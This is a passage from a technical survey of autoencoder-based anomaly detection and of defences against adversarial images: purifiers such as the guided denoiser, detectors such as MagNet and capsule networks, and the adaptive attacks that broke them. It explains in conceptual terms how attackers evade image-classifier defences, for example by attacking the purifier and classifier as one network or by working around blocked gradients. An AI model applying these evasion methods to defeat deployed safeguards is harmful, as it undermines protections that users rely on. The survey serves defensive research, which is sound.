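| Push-pull | 43.4 dB | 30.5 dB | 0.929 |
| Push-pull with a second autoencoder | 43.1 dB | 31.8 dB | 0.941 |

The VAE's squared error was about nine times as high on sharp images as on blurred ones, a clear case of the simplicity bias. The plain autoencoder reconstructed both almost perfectly. The push-pull network lost some accuracy on sharp images but much more on blurred ones, so its error became useful for detecting blur.

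The push-pull network also detected rain and underwater scenes, with AUROCs of 0.946 and 0.967, although the artificial damage used in training included only blur, sensor noise, rescaling and JPEG compression. This is evidence against the strictest form of Pinon and colleagues' objection, since the artificial damage didn't have to match the real damage exactly. But on the mildest blur, the network's AUROC was only 0.608, lower than the plain autoencoder's 0.727.

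### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Pixel errors can be large even where an image has no anomaly. If a reconstruction of wood grain places a thin white line on a black background one pixel too far to the left, two pixels each have a squared error of 1, while a scratch that darkens a pixel by 0.3 has a squared error of only 0.09. The features of a pretrained image classifier are less sensitive to exact positions. A feature that responds to a line anywhere in a small patch barely changes when the line moves by a pixel, and other features may respond to the scratch.

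The results that Adey and colleagues list for earlier methods show that features help on some textures but not others. On images of tile, an autoencoder trained on squared pixel error had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance, while a method that grouped features from a pretrained network, without any autoencoder, reached 0.93. On images of a wire grid, the autoencoder reached 0.90 and the feature method only 0.59. The autoencoder did better on the grid because a regular pattern is easy to reconstruct pixel by pixel, whereas no network can predict every speck in a tile.

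An autoencoder that reconstructs features can still learn to copy them, defects included, as You and colleagues found. *Dinomaly* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) changes the network and its loss to discourage this copying. It applies a denoising autoencoder to features from a frozen DINOv2 model. During training, it randomly sets some of the numbers in the bottleneck to zero, so the decoder has to restore normal features from incomplete ones. The decoder also spreads its attention over the whole image, which makes copying each patch from itself harder. The loss gives less weight to parts that the network already reconstructs well, so training doesn't keep pushing it towards a perfect copy.

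Dinomaly used one network for all 15 categories of MVTec AD and separated defective from defect-free images with an AUROC of 0.996. That leaves almost no room for improvement on this benchmark, but it reached only 0.893 on Real-IAD, a larger collection of industrial parts. In 2025, the makers of MVTec AD released a harder successor, MVTec AD 2, which includes transparent objects, very small defects and changes in lighting. When they first tested leading methods on it, the average score was below 60% on a measure of how much of each defect a detector marks while flagging few normal pixels. This measure is stricter than AUROC for whole images, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Dinomaly's.

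Feature reconstruction also depends on what the pretrained network learned. Two images with the same features get the same score, however much their pixels differ. A network trained on photographs may have no useful features for the jets in a particle detector.

### Regions that training never probes

Training can raise the error only on the inputs it uses and on others that the network happens to treat similarly. For the push-pull loss, Yamaç and colleagues prove that if the second term is at most ε for a damaged example, the error on that example is at least α·d(s̃, s) − ε. They note that this guarantee covers only the kinds of damage sampled in training. Suppose a room has two thermometers, and the training damage changes one at a time by up to 5 degrees. The network may learn to flag disagreements between them, but the guarantee does not cover a case where both read 100.

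A normalised autoencoder's sampler could reach that room by drifting along the diagonal, but it takes a limited number of steps, and the CMS Collaboration lists poor sampling among the remaining ways the method can fail. Dividing each of just eight features into ten intervals gives 100 million combinations, while the CMS Collaboration trained on batches of 4,096 examples. Dividing each of 784 pixels the same way gives 10⁷⁸⁴ combinations, so training can visit only a tiny fraction of them. For the rest, the designer has to rely on how the network happens to generalise.

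## Can an autoencoder remove an adversarial perturbation?

A purifier is a model that tries to remove any adversarial perturbation from an input before it reaches a classifier. Purifying an input is harder than detecting an anomaly, because the purifier has to repair the input well enough for the classifier to label it correctly. Researchers have tried autoencoders for this since at least 2014.

The argument for using autoencoders is that a small arbitrary change to the pixels almost always moves an image off the data manifold. A classifier trains only on images near the manifold, so its training does little to control its output elsewhere, which attackers can exploit. A denoising autoencoder moves inputs back towards the manifold, so it should remove most of the perturbation and leave the picture recognisable.

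The thermometer denoiser keeps 94% of a deviation along the diagonal and 4% of one across it. It therefore shrinks a change of length 0.3 across the diagonal to about 0.01, but shrinks a change of the same length along the diagonal only to 0.28. In images, random noise is almost entirely across the directions in which the data vary, so a denoiser can remove it.

Unlike random noise, however, an adversarial perturbation is chosen to change the classifier's output. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of 784 pixels a weight of a or −a. If every pixel changes by ε, up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the classifier's score typically moves by √784 · εa = 28εa. If the sign of each change matches the sign of that pixel's weight, nothing cancels and the score moves by 784εa. The adversarial perturbation is the same size as the random one but has 28 times the typical effect.

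### What the attacker knows

How well a purifier works depends on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker knows the classifier but not the purifier, and designs the perturbation against the classifier alone. An adaptive attacker knows both and designs the perturbation against the whole system. Some studies also test attackers who can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

Suppose a classifier estimates how warm a room is from the score (3x₁ − x₂)/2. When the two readings are equal, the score equals the temperature, so the classifier works perfectly on normal data. But the score is twice as sensitive to changes across the diagonal as to changes along it. With a perturbation of length 0.3, an attacker can move the score by 0.47. If the thermometer denoiser cleans the readings first, the same perturbation moves the score by only 0.10. An adaptive attacker would choose a perturbation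 almost exactly along the diagonal, which moves the score by 0.20 even after denoising.

Here the purifier helps against both attackers, and the adaptive attack has nearly the same effect as a real change in temperature. But this denoiser is exactly right for its data, while a network trained on images is only approximately right, and an adaptive attacker can search for inputs where it is wrong.

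### Gu and Rigazio's experiment

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested whether autoencoders could remove adversarial perturbations from images of handwritten digits. Their four classifiers misclassified at most 2% of ordinary test digits but at least 99.6% of digits with perturbations designed against them.

The autoencoder's layers had 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units. Gu and Rigazio trained it to turn perturbed digits into the originals and to return clean digits unchanged. When they put it in front of the classifier that the training perturbations were designed against, the error on new perturbed digits fell to between 2.2% and 2.7%. On perturbations designed against a different classifier, the error was at most 9.2%.

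An ordinary denoising autoencoder, trained only on digits with Gaussian noise, also worked fairly well. The error on perturbed digits was between 4.9% and 11.5% with noise of standard deviation 0.1 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), and between 10.0% and 16.3% with a standard deviation of 0.5. Blurring the image was much less effective. A strong blur reduced the convolutional classifier's error on perturbed digits from 100% to 44%, but raised its error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%.

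In all these tests, the attacker was unaware of the autoencoder. Gu and Rigazio then treated the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network and looked for the smallest perturbations that would fool it. They found some for almost every digit, and these were smaller than the perturbations needed to fool the classifier alone. For a classifier with two layers of 100 units, the average distortion fell from 0.084 to 0.049, and for the convolutional classifier it fell from 0.095 to 0.038. (Gu and Rigazio define distortion as the mean squared change per pixel, but these figures are probably its square root. A mean square of 0.084 would be a typical change of 0.29 per pixel, which is easy to see.)

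They suggest that the autoencoder has more blind spots because it trained without knowledge of the classification task. For the version trained on Gaussian noise, they attribute this to imperfect training. But even a perfectly trained denoiser amplifies some changes. In the building with rooms at 18 or 22 degrees, and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best denoiser turns readings of 19.9 and 20.1 into about 19.6 and 20.4. It pulls each reading towards the nearer group, so small differences near the midpoint become almost four times as large.

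Putting a denoiser in front of a classifier can make an attack easier. If the classifier raises an alarm above 21 degrees, an attacker has to add 3 degrees to the reading from an 18-degree room to set it off. With the denoiser, adding 2.27 degrees is enough, because the denoiser turns 20.27 into 21. But the denoiser makes it harder to silence the alarm in a 22-degree room, where the attacker has to subtract 1.73 degrees instead of 1.

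Gu and Rigazio concluded that the classifier itself should learn to ignore small changes. Their Deep Contractive Network has no purifier. It extends the penalty that Rifai and colleagues used in contractive autoencoders to a whole classifier, with the objective

L(t, y) + Σ λ_j ‖∂h_j/∂h_{j−1}‖

where L is the classification error, t the correct label, y the network's output and h_j the output of layer j. Ideally, the penalty would apply to the sensitivity of the final output to the input, but that takes too much computation. Penalising each layer separately is cheaper, and it works because the sensitivity of the whole network is a product of the sensitivities of its layers. The drawback is that it also limits what the network can represent.

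| Classifier | Distortion needed, classifier alone | With an autoencoder in front | With the contractive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Built on an autoencoder | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

With the penalty, an attacker needed 8% to 27% more distortion to fool the network, but the error rate on clean digits rose by up to half a percentage point. The improvement is modest, since an attacker could still fool the network on every digit with slightly larger changes.

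### Small errors that grow

Photographs are harder to purify than digits, partly because removing most of a perturbation may not be enough. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this on ImageNet photographs using the exact perturbations, which a real defender would not know. They could therefore erase any share of a perturbation without harming the picture. Their classifier correctly labelled about 79% of clean photographs and 11% of photographs whose pixel values had been changed by up to 8/255. Erasing half the perturbation made almost no difference, and erasing 80% raised accuracy only to 17%.

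The linear classifier shows why a small part of the perturbation is enough. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker chooses the sign of every change, a fifth of the perturbation still moves the score about 78 times as much as random noise over the whole image would.

Niu and colleagues also separated the perturbation into fine detail (high frequencies) and broad variation (low frequencies). On ImageNet, erasing either one alone did little to restore accuracy, although Gu and Rigazio had concluded from their blurring tests that adversarial noise is mostly fine detail. Erasing both could bring accuracy back to around 70%. A purifier that only smooths the image would therefore leave enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier.

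In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a denoiser to minimise pixel error, then compared the classifier's responses to denoised and clean images at each layer. The remaining difference was small in the pixels but grew from layer to layer, and by the last layer it was almost as large as without the denoiser. If each of ten layers enlarged the relative difference by 30%, for example, it would end up almost 14 times as large as it started. Random noise grew much less.

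Liao and colleagues therefore trained the denoiser on the difference that matters to the classifier. Their guided denoiser minimises

‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

where x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoised version of the perturbed image, and f gives the activations of one of the classifier's last layers. In the version they preferred, f gives the classifier's raw score for each class. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and training doesn't require labels. The denoiser is a U-net, an autoencoder with extra connections that carry fine detail from each encoder layer directly to the matching decoder layer.

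They trained it on 210,000 images, made by applying several kinds of attack to 30,000 ImageNet photographs. The next table gives the results against attackers who did not know about the defense.

| Purifier | Pixel error at 4/255 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0177 | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Bottleneck denoising autoencoder | 0.0359 | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% |
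| U-net trained on pixel error | 0.0140 | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| U-net trained on class scores | – | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |

Pixel error is a poor guide to how well a purifier works. The bottleneck autoencoder blurred the photographs, which doubled the pixel error, but it restored far more accuracy than the U-net trained on pixels. The blurring presumably removed much of the perturbation along with the detail, and the lost detail would explain the low accuracy on clean images.

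The guided denoiser's outputs differed more from the clean photographs, pixel by pixel, than the perturbed inputs did, so it didn't bring images back to the manifold. Liao and colleagues concluded that it removes part of the perturbation and adds another that pushes the classifier back towards the right answer. A denoiser trained with one network also helped a different one, raising its accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7% at 16/255, close to the 72.9% achieved with a denoiser trained for that network. The denoiser also worked on 250 object classes absent from its training data. An entry based on the method came first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition on defending classifiers.

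### Purifier and classifier as one network

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) tested the guided denoiser against an adaptive attacker. An attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255 reduced accuracy to 0%. They could also make the classifier give any wrong answer they chose, every time. They needed no new technique, because the denoiser and the classifier behind it are both ordinary differentiable networks.

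Liao and colleagues described their tests as "white-box", which usually means that the attacker knows everything, but a footnote acknowledged that their attackers didn't know about the denoiser. They also argued that attackers rarely have full knowledge of a real system, so other kinds of attack matter more. Athalye and Carlini replied that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. In their experience, defences that fail against a fully informed attacker also tend to fail against one who doesn't know the defence's exact weights.

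Any purifier r followed by a classifier f forms a single function, f(r(x)), with its own weaknesses. Adding r changes which perturbations cause errors, so those designed against f alone often fail. But training r to remove known perturbations doesn't ensure that others won't cause errors in the combined function.

Some purifiers appear to escape this objection because standard attacks on the whole system fail. Those attacks rely on the gradient, which indicates how each pixel affects the output. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified three ways a defence can block this information. It may contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that a gradient calculated once is wrong the next time. Or it may repeat a calculation so many times that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use.

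Blocking the gradient can make adversarial perturbations harder to find, but the same perturbations would still fool the system. An attacker can get around this especially easily when the defence is a purifier. The purifier's output has to look much like its input, so the classifier's own gradient is still a fair approximation of the whole system's gradient. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on blocked gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partially.

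One of the seven was PixelDefend, a purifier based directly on the manifold argument. It replaces each input with a nearby image that has a higher probability under a model of images. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and considered an attack on the whole system impractical. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 9%.

Defense-GAN replaces a digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Its failure affects the manifold argument itself, because Athalye and colleagues found images on the generator's manifold that looked almost the same as the original digit but fooled the classifier. A perfect purifier of this kind would return such images unchanged, just as the thermometer network returns (2.1, 2.1). The real Defense-GAN was harder to attack than a perfect one because its search for the closest digit is imprecise,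 but 45% of attacks still succeeded.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of blocked gradients. For example, accuracy may not fall to zero even when the attacker can change the image without limit, or an attacker who knows less may do better than one who knows more. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still be unsound. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that their list might be incomplete.

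Some researchers still treat blocked gradients as an advantage. In *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022) purify an image by adjusting it in small steps to lower its reconstruction error, because the denoiser's own output is blurred. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, this raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 13% to 95%, compared with 91% when they used the output directly. They also count it as an advantage that the procedure isn't differentiable and therefore can't be attacked directly. They report that it withstood an adaptive attack of their own design, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack may have failed only because it was poor, and a single better one would be enough to break the defence.

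### When the manifold argument holds

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, worked out conditions under which lowering the reconstruction error restores the right answer. Let τ be the largest change to an image that never alters what a person sees in it, and κ the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the clean image. If the classifier, which works on the code, gives the class that a person would see in the decoded image, the argument covers perturbations of size up to (τ − κ)/2.

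Suppose τ is 0.3 and κ is 0.1, so the limit is 0.1. If a perturbation within this limit makes the classifier err, the decoded image must show something else, so it differs from the clean image by more than 0.3. The perturbed image differs from the clean one by at most 0.1, so it must differ from its own reconstruction by more than 0.2. Every successful attack within the limit therefore produces a reconstruction error more than twice the clean error.

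The purifier now searches for an image within 0.1 of the perturbed one whose reconstruction error is at most 0.1. Any such image is within 0.2 of the clean image, and its reconstruction is within 0.3 of the clean image. The reconstruction therefore shows the right class, and the classifier outputs that class.

Most purifiers don't meet these conditions, because designers train the classifier and the autoencoder separately and nothing makes them agree. Nobody can check that they agree for every code, since a person would have to look at every possible decoded image. Yang and colleagues try to approximate this agreement by training a VAE and a classifier on the same code. They then purify an image by adjusting it to raise the VAE's lower bound on the log-probability, which includes the reconstruction error.

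On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a plain autoencoder that lowers only the reconstruction error was 13.7% accurate against a strong attack designed without knowledge of the defense and 0.7% accurate against an adaptive attack. The VAE version reached 58.8% and 47.4% respectively, and a larger network reached 57.2% against the adaptive attack. With the larger network, accuracy on clean images fell from 94.8% to 85.1%, and classifying an image took roughly 100 times as much computation. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer examples of each class, the method was only 43.0% accurate on clean images and 16.9% accurate under attack.

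These results support the idea that the classifier and decoder need to agree, but the figures for adaptive attacks are upper limits, because the attacks used an approximate gradient and a better one could lower them.

### Training the purifier against adaptive attackers

Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, the two that didn't rely on blocked gradients both used adversarial training. This means attacking the classifier throughout training and teaching it to classify the perturbed images correctly. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255. However, adversarial training can take 10 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, and developers must repeat it for every classifier they want to protect.

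Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, applied adversarial training to the purifier and left the classifier unchanged. For each training image x with label y, their objective is

max L(f(r(x + δ)), y) + λ D(r(x), x)

where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. L is the classification error, and D is the reconstruction error on the clean image. Training adjusts only the purifier r. Because the attack targets f(r(x)) as it stands at each step, the purifier keeps meeting perturbations designed to get past it. The guided denoiser trained only on perturbations made in advance, without it in place.

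On handwritten digits, the purifier kept 94.8% accuracy against an adaptive attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The guided denoiser kept 1.3%, and an adversarially trained classifier kept 97.2%. Defending against attacks was much harder on CIFAR-10.

| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.2% | 10.4% |
| Guided denoiser | 83.3% | 9.7% |
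| Adversarially trained purifier | 63.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 71.1% | 48.2% |

The purifier gives protection, but it lowers clean accuracy by about 26 percentage points, and the adversarially trained classifier is better in both columns. Li and colleagues expected the purifier to do worse, since it has to work with a fixed classifier.

The protection also depends on how the attacker measures the size of a perturbation. Training used perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel. Against an attack that minimises the total length of the perturbation, accuracy with the purifier was 0.2% on CIFAR-10, and the adversarially trained classifier did no better. On digits, accuracy with the purifier was 82.7% against the same kind of attack. That figure is suspicious because an attack with no fixed limit on the perturbation should always succeed, so this one may have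 stopped too early.

The main advantage of an adversarially trained purifier is that developers can reuse it with other classifiers. Li and colleagues put the digit purifier in front of classifiers it hadn't been trained with, and attacked each new combination adaptively. Accuracy was between 88% and 91% for three other convolutional classifiers, but only 72% for one made of fully connected layers. Training the purifier with three classifiers at once raised that 72% to 85%. They didn't test reuse on CIFAR-10.

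Later work usually starts from a purifier already trained to generate or restore images. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) fine-tunes such a purifier by adding a classification loss on perturbed images to its original loss, again with the classifier's weights fixed. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that purifiers fine-tuned with one classifier also protected two others without retraining. Its best version reached 36.87% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, the highest in its comparison, so even with recent purifiers, classifiers lose most of the accuracy they have on clean photographs.

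A purifier trained on one kind of attack may not handle another. *FlowPure* (2025) describes a purifier that learns to turn perturbed images into clean ones. It reports that training on large perturbations prepared the purifier well for smaller, more specialised ones, but that training on the specialised ones worked less well for large ones. Purifiers can sometimes work on new kinds of image too. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) describes one trained on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 that left a classifier with about 75% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, compared with 80.85% without a purifier.

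*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that perturbations designed against one purifier can also get past related ones, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which purifier a system uses.

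## Can reconstruction error detect adversarial inputs?

A system that detects a perturbed image can reject it, request another one, or pass it to a person instead of trying to repair it. If a perturbation moves an image off the data manifold, an autoencoder trained on normal images should reconstruct it badly, as it does with many other anomalies. But attackers keep perturbations small, and a small change may barely raise the reconstruction error.

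*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) rejects inputs that seem to lie far from the manifold of normal images and purifies the rest before classifying them. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains only on normal images, so it isn't designed around any particular attack.

### MagNet's detectors and reformer

The first kind of detector in MagNet calculates the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖_p

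where r is an autoencoder and p determines how the differences between pixels are combined. With p = 1, the detector adds up their absolute values. With p = 2, it takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives large differences more weight. For example, ten pixels that are off by 0.1 and a single pixel that is off by 1 both give an error of 1 with p = 1, but 0.32 and 1 with p = 2. Meng and Chen set the threshold so that the detector rejects no more than a chosen share of held-out normal images.

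The second kind of detector uses the classifier as well. Let f(x) be the probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible classes. A normal image barely changes when the autoencoder reconstructs it, so f(x) and f(r(x)) should be similar. With a perturbed image, even a slight reconstruction error can mean that the autoencoder has removed enough of the perturbation to change the classifier's answer. The detector measures this change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P = f(x) and Q = f(r(x)):

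JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and it can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose there are two classes with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If reconstruction changes these to 85% and 15%, the divergence is 0.003. If it changes them to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.28.

A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with an exponential function. If the classifier is very confident, reconstruction can change the scores a lot but barely change the probabilities. For example, if the scores of two classes differ by 30 before reconstruction and by 10 afterwards, the leading class has a probability above 99.99% in both cases. Meng and Chen therefore divide the scores by a constant T before converting them. With T = 10, the probability falls from 95% to 73%.

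MagNet rejects an input if any of its detectors rejects it. Otherwise, another autoencoder, called the reformer, reconstructs the input and passes the result to the classifier.

### Results against unaware attackers

For handwritten digits, Meng and Chen used two reconstruction-error detectors, each set to reject at most 0.1% of held-out normal images. For CIFAR-10, they used one reconstruction-error detector with a limit of 0.5% and two divergence detectors with a limit of 1% each. They tested ten attacks on each data set, all by attackers unaware of MagNet. In the table, a perturbed image counts as a success if it is either rejected or classified correctly.

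| Images | Classifier alone | With MagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Digits, nine of the attacks | 0% to 96.8% | 99.2% to 100% |
| Digits, the remaining attack | 0% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10, all ten attacks | 0% to 46.0% | 76.3% to 100% |

Some of the attacks on digits were weak, and one left the undefended classifier 96.8% accurate. Stronger attacks better show how MagNet's reformer and detectors work together. As Meng and Chen increased the strength of one attack on CIFAR-10, the reformer became less effective but the detectors caught more. At intermediate strengths, some perturbations were too strong to remove and too weak to detect, though MagNet still stopped more than 80% of the attacks.

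When the attacker knew the reformer's weights, accuracy fell to about 0%. Meng and Chen consider such attacks very hard to prevent, and instead try to keep the attacker guessing, much as a cipher relies on a secret key. They trained eight autoencoders together and had MagNet pick one at random as its reformer. The training objective was

Σ MSE(x, rᵢ(x)) − α Σ MSE(rᵢ(x), r̄(x))

where MSE is the mean squared error, r̄(x) is the average of the eight reconstructions, and α is 0.2. The second term rewards the autoencoders for differing from each other.

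The MagNet paper tested random selection among eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, without the detectors. Perturbations designed against one autoencoder almost always worked when MagNet used that one, but accuracy stayed above 90% when it used any other. With random selection, accuracy was about 81%, as expected if the attacker guesses correctly one time in eight. This result holds only for an attacker who prepares for a single autoencoder.

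### Two later evaluations

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested MagNet against the kind of attacker that the random choice was meant to stop. This attacker knows that MagNet is in use and what the classifier's weights are, but not the weights of MagNet's autoencoders. The attacks succeeded on 99% of digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, making the system output a wrong class that the attacker had chosen in advance.

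MagNet forced the attacker to use larger perturbations, raising their average length from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. But if a perturbation of length 0.45 is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by only about 2/255. The autoencoders evidently shared many weaknesses, so choosing one at random gave little protection.

Carlini and Wagner also defeated APE-GAN, a similar purifier, on every image they tried. Purification moved the perturbed images farther from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8 units.

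MagNet can also fail against attackers who don't know it exists. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared two ways of keeping a perturbation small. One limits only its length, and the other also limits the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to leave unimportant pixels untouched. With the added limit, about 90% of the adversarial examples got past MagNet on digits and about 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% without it. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and couldn't reproduce the original results, so their copy may have been weaker than Meng and Chen's version.

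Adding two divergence detectors to MagNet for digits lowered the share of perturbed images that got through from 90% to 56%, but accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.1% to 97.8%. Using much larger autoencoders helped against perturbations limited only by length, but the share of the other kind that got through rose to 94% on both data sets. The larger autoencoders may have reproduced more of these perturbations, which would make the perturbations harder to detect and remove.

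### Small perturbations and ordinary variation

Some normal images are harder to reconstruct than others, and this variation can hide the effect of a perturbation. Suppose the mean squared errors of normal images follow a normal distribution with mean 0.004 and standard deviation 0.002, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A threshold that rejects 5% of normal images is then about 0.0073. Suppose also that an attacker changes every pixel value by 8/255 and the autoencoder removes the perturbation completely. The input still contains the perturbation and the output doesn't, so the error rises by about (8/255)², or 0.001, if the perturbation is unrelated to the existing errors. This increase is half a standard deviation, so the detector rejects only 12% of the perturbed images.

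If the autoencoder copies part of the perturbation instead, the reconstruction error usually rises even less. The detector and the reformer therefore tend to fail on the same perturbations, the ones the autoencoder copies.

An adaptive attacker can also choose a perturbation that keeps the reconstruction error low. In the two-thermometer example, the classifier score is (3x₁ − x₂)/2. Suppose normal pairs can disagree by up to 0.3 degrees, so the detector rejects only errors above 0.0225. If the readings start out equal, the most effective perturbation of length 0.3 moves the score by 0.47, but the detector rejects it because its error is 0.036. Raising only the first reading by 0.3 moves the score almost as much, by 0.45, and the detector accepts it because its error is exactly 0.0225.

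### Reconstructing from the predicted class

In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) made it harder to satisfy both constraints by making the reconstruction depend on the classifier's prediction. They used a capsule network, a classifier that computes a separate vector of numbers, called a capsule, for each class. The vector's length indicates whether that class is present, and its direction describes features such as the slant of a digit. The decoder rebuilds the whole image from the predicted class's capsule alone. If a perturbation makes the network classify a 4 as a 0, the decoder has to rebuild the 4 from the capsule for zeros, which usually produces a large error.

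Let v_c be the capsule for class c, f(x) the predicted class, and r the decoder. The detector rejects x if

‖r(v_{f(x)}) − x‖₂ > θ

In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), Qin, Frosst and colleagues set the detection threshold θ to reject 5% of held-out normal images. They compared the capsule network with two convolutional classifiers. One reconstructed the image from only the units assigned to the predicted class, and the other from all the units in the same layer. They mainly measured the undetected rate, the share of all attempted attacks that both fool the classifier and get past the detector.

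Against attackers who ignored the detector, the undetected rate on handwritten digits was 0% for three of the four attacks, whichever network was attacked. The fourth attack did best when any wrong class counted as a success, with an undetected rate of 19% for the capsule network, 28% for the convolutional network that used the predicted class, and 63% for the one that didn't. The detector also caught errors caused by accidental damage. The capsule network misclassified 92% of digits with altered contrast, but the detector rejected practically all of those errors.

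Adaptive attackers were much more successful. The next table gives their undetected rates when they had to produce a particular wrong class.

| Network | Digits | Clothing | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 33.7% | 29.8% | 79.2% |
| Convolutional, predicted class only | 68.1% | 84.4% | 97.9% |
| Convolutional, all units | 71.2% | 88.4% | 99.3% |

When any wrong class counted as a success, the capsule network's rates were 37.9%, 75.5% and 97.5%. Its advantage may also be smaller than these figures suggest. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021) found that the step combining capsules partly blocks the gradient. A stronger test raised the undetected rate on clothing from 78.2% to 86.1%, above the 81.2% of a convolutional network that also used the predicted class.

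Qin and colleagues expect difficulties with more complex photographs, partly because pixel error is a poor measure of similarity. The decoder also has to rebuild the entire picture from the code for one object, and a capsule's code for a dog need not include anything about the sofa behind it.

### When the image resembles the wrong class

Frosst and colleagues noticed that an attacker who wants a low reconstruction error typically has to make the image look like the wrong class. The decoder has learned to draw zeros from the capsule for zeros, so an image it reproduces well from that capsule is likely to look like a zero. Qin and colleagues saw this in many of the house numbers that got past the capsule network's detector, but rarely with convolutional networks. They argue that such images are no longer adversarial, and that a detector is arguably right to accept them.

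A follow-up, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020), tested this on people. It adds two detectors to the capsule network. One rejects an image if a different class's capsule reconstructs it better. The other rejects it if the network classifies the image and its reconstruction differently, much like MagNet's comparison of probabilities. Five people labelled each image in a set of house numbers altered by up to 16/255. Counting only unanimous answers, they gave the attacker's target class for 69.7% of the images that had fooled the capsule network and escaped detection. For an ordinary convolutional network without a detector, the figure was 14.3%. In both cases, the attackers knew the network's design but not its weights. When they also knew the weights, fewer of the images that got past the capsule network looked like the target class.

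Whether this counts as success depends on what the system is for. If it should read images as people do, it is right to read an altered 3 as an 8 when people also see an 8. But if somebody alters a photograph of house number 3 to redirect a parcel, and the parcel goes to number 8, a detector meant to catch tampering has failed, even though the classifier's decision was reasonable.

The argument is also weaker for images other than house numbers. On CIFAR-10, 28.9% of adaptive attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeeded without detection, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. That rate is far lower than the 97.8% and 98.4% for two earlier detectors that didn't use reconstruction. But Qin and colleagues report that the altered CIFAR-10 images didn't reliably resemble the target class, so many of these undetected attacks are probably ordinary failures of the defense.

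### Checking the code as well as the reconstruction

Some recent work looks for perturbations in the code, in case the reconstruction error doesn't reveal them. Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026), in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, trained a variational autoencoder to place the codes of each class near a fixed centre, as Deep SVDD does with a single class. Their anomaly score is

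min_k ‖z − c_k‖² + β‖x − x̂‖²

where c_k is the centre for class k and β is 0.1. Like MagNet, the system rejects inputs with high scores and passes reconstructions of the others to a classifier. Matsumura and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, against both unaware and adaptive attackers.

| Input | Rejected | Accepted and classified correctly | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
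| Normal images | 9.2% | 79.5% | – |
| Unaware attacker | 11.1% | 68.3% | 79.3% |
| Adaptive attacker who ignores the detector | 30.1% | 0.2% | 30.3% |
| Adaptive attacker who also tries to evade it | 16.0% | 38.4% | 54.4% |

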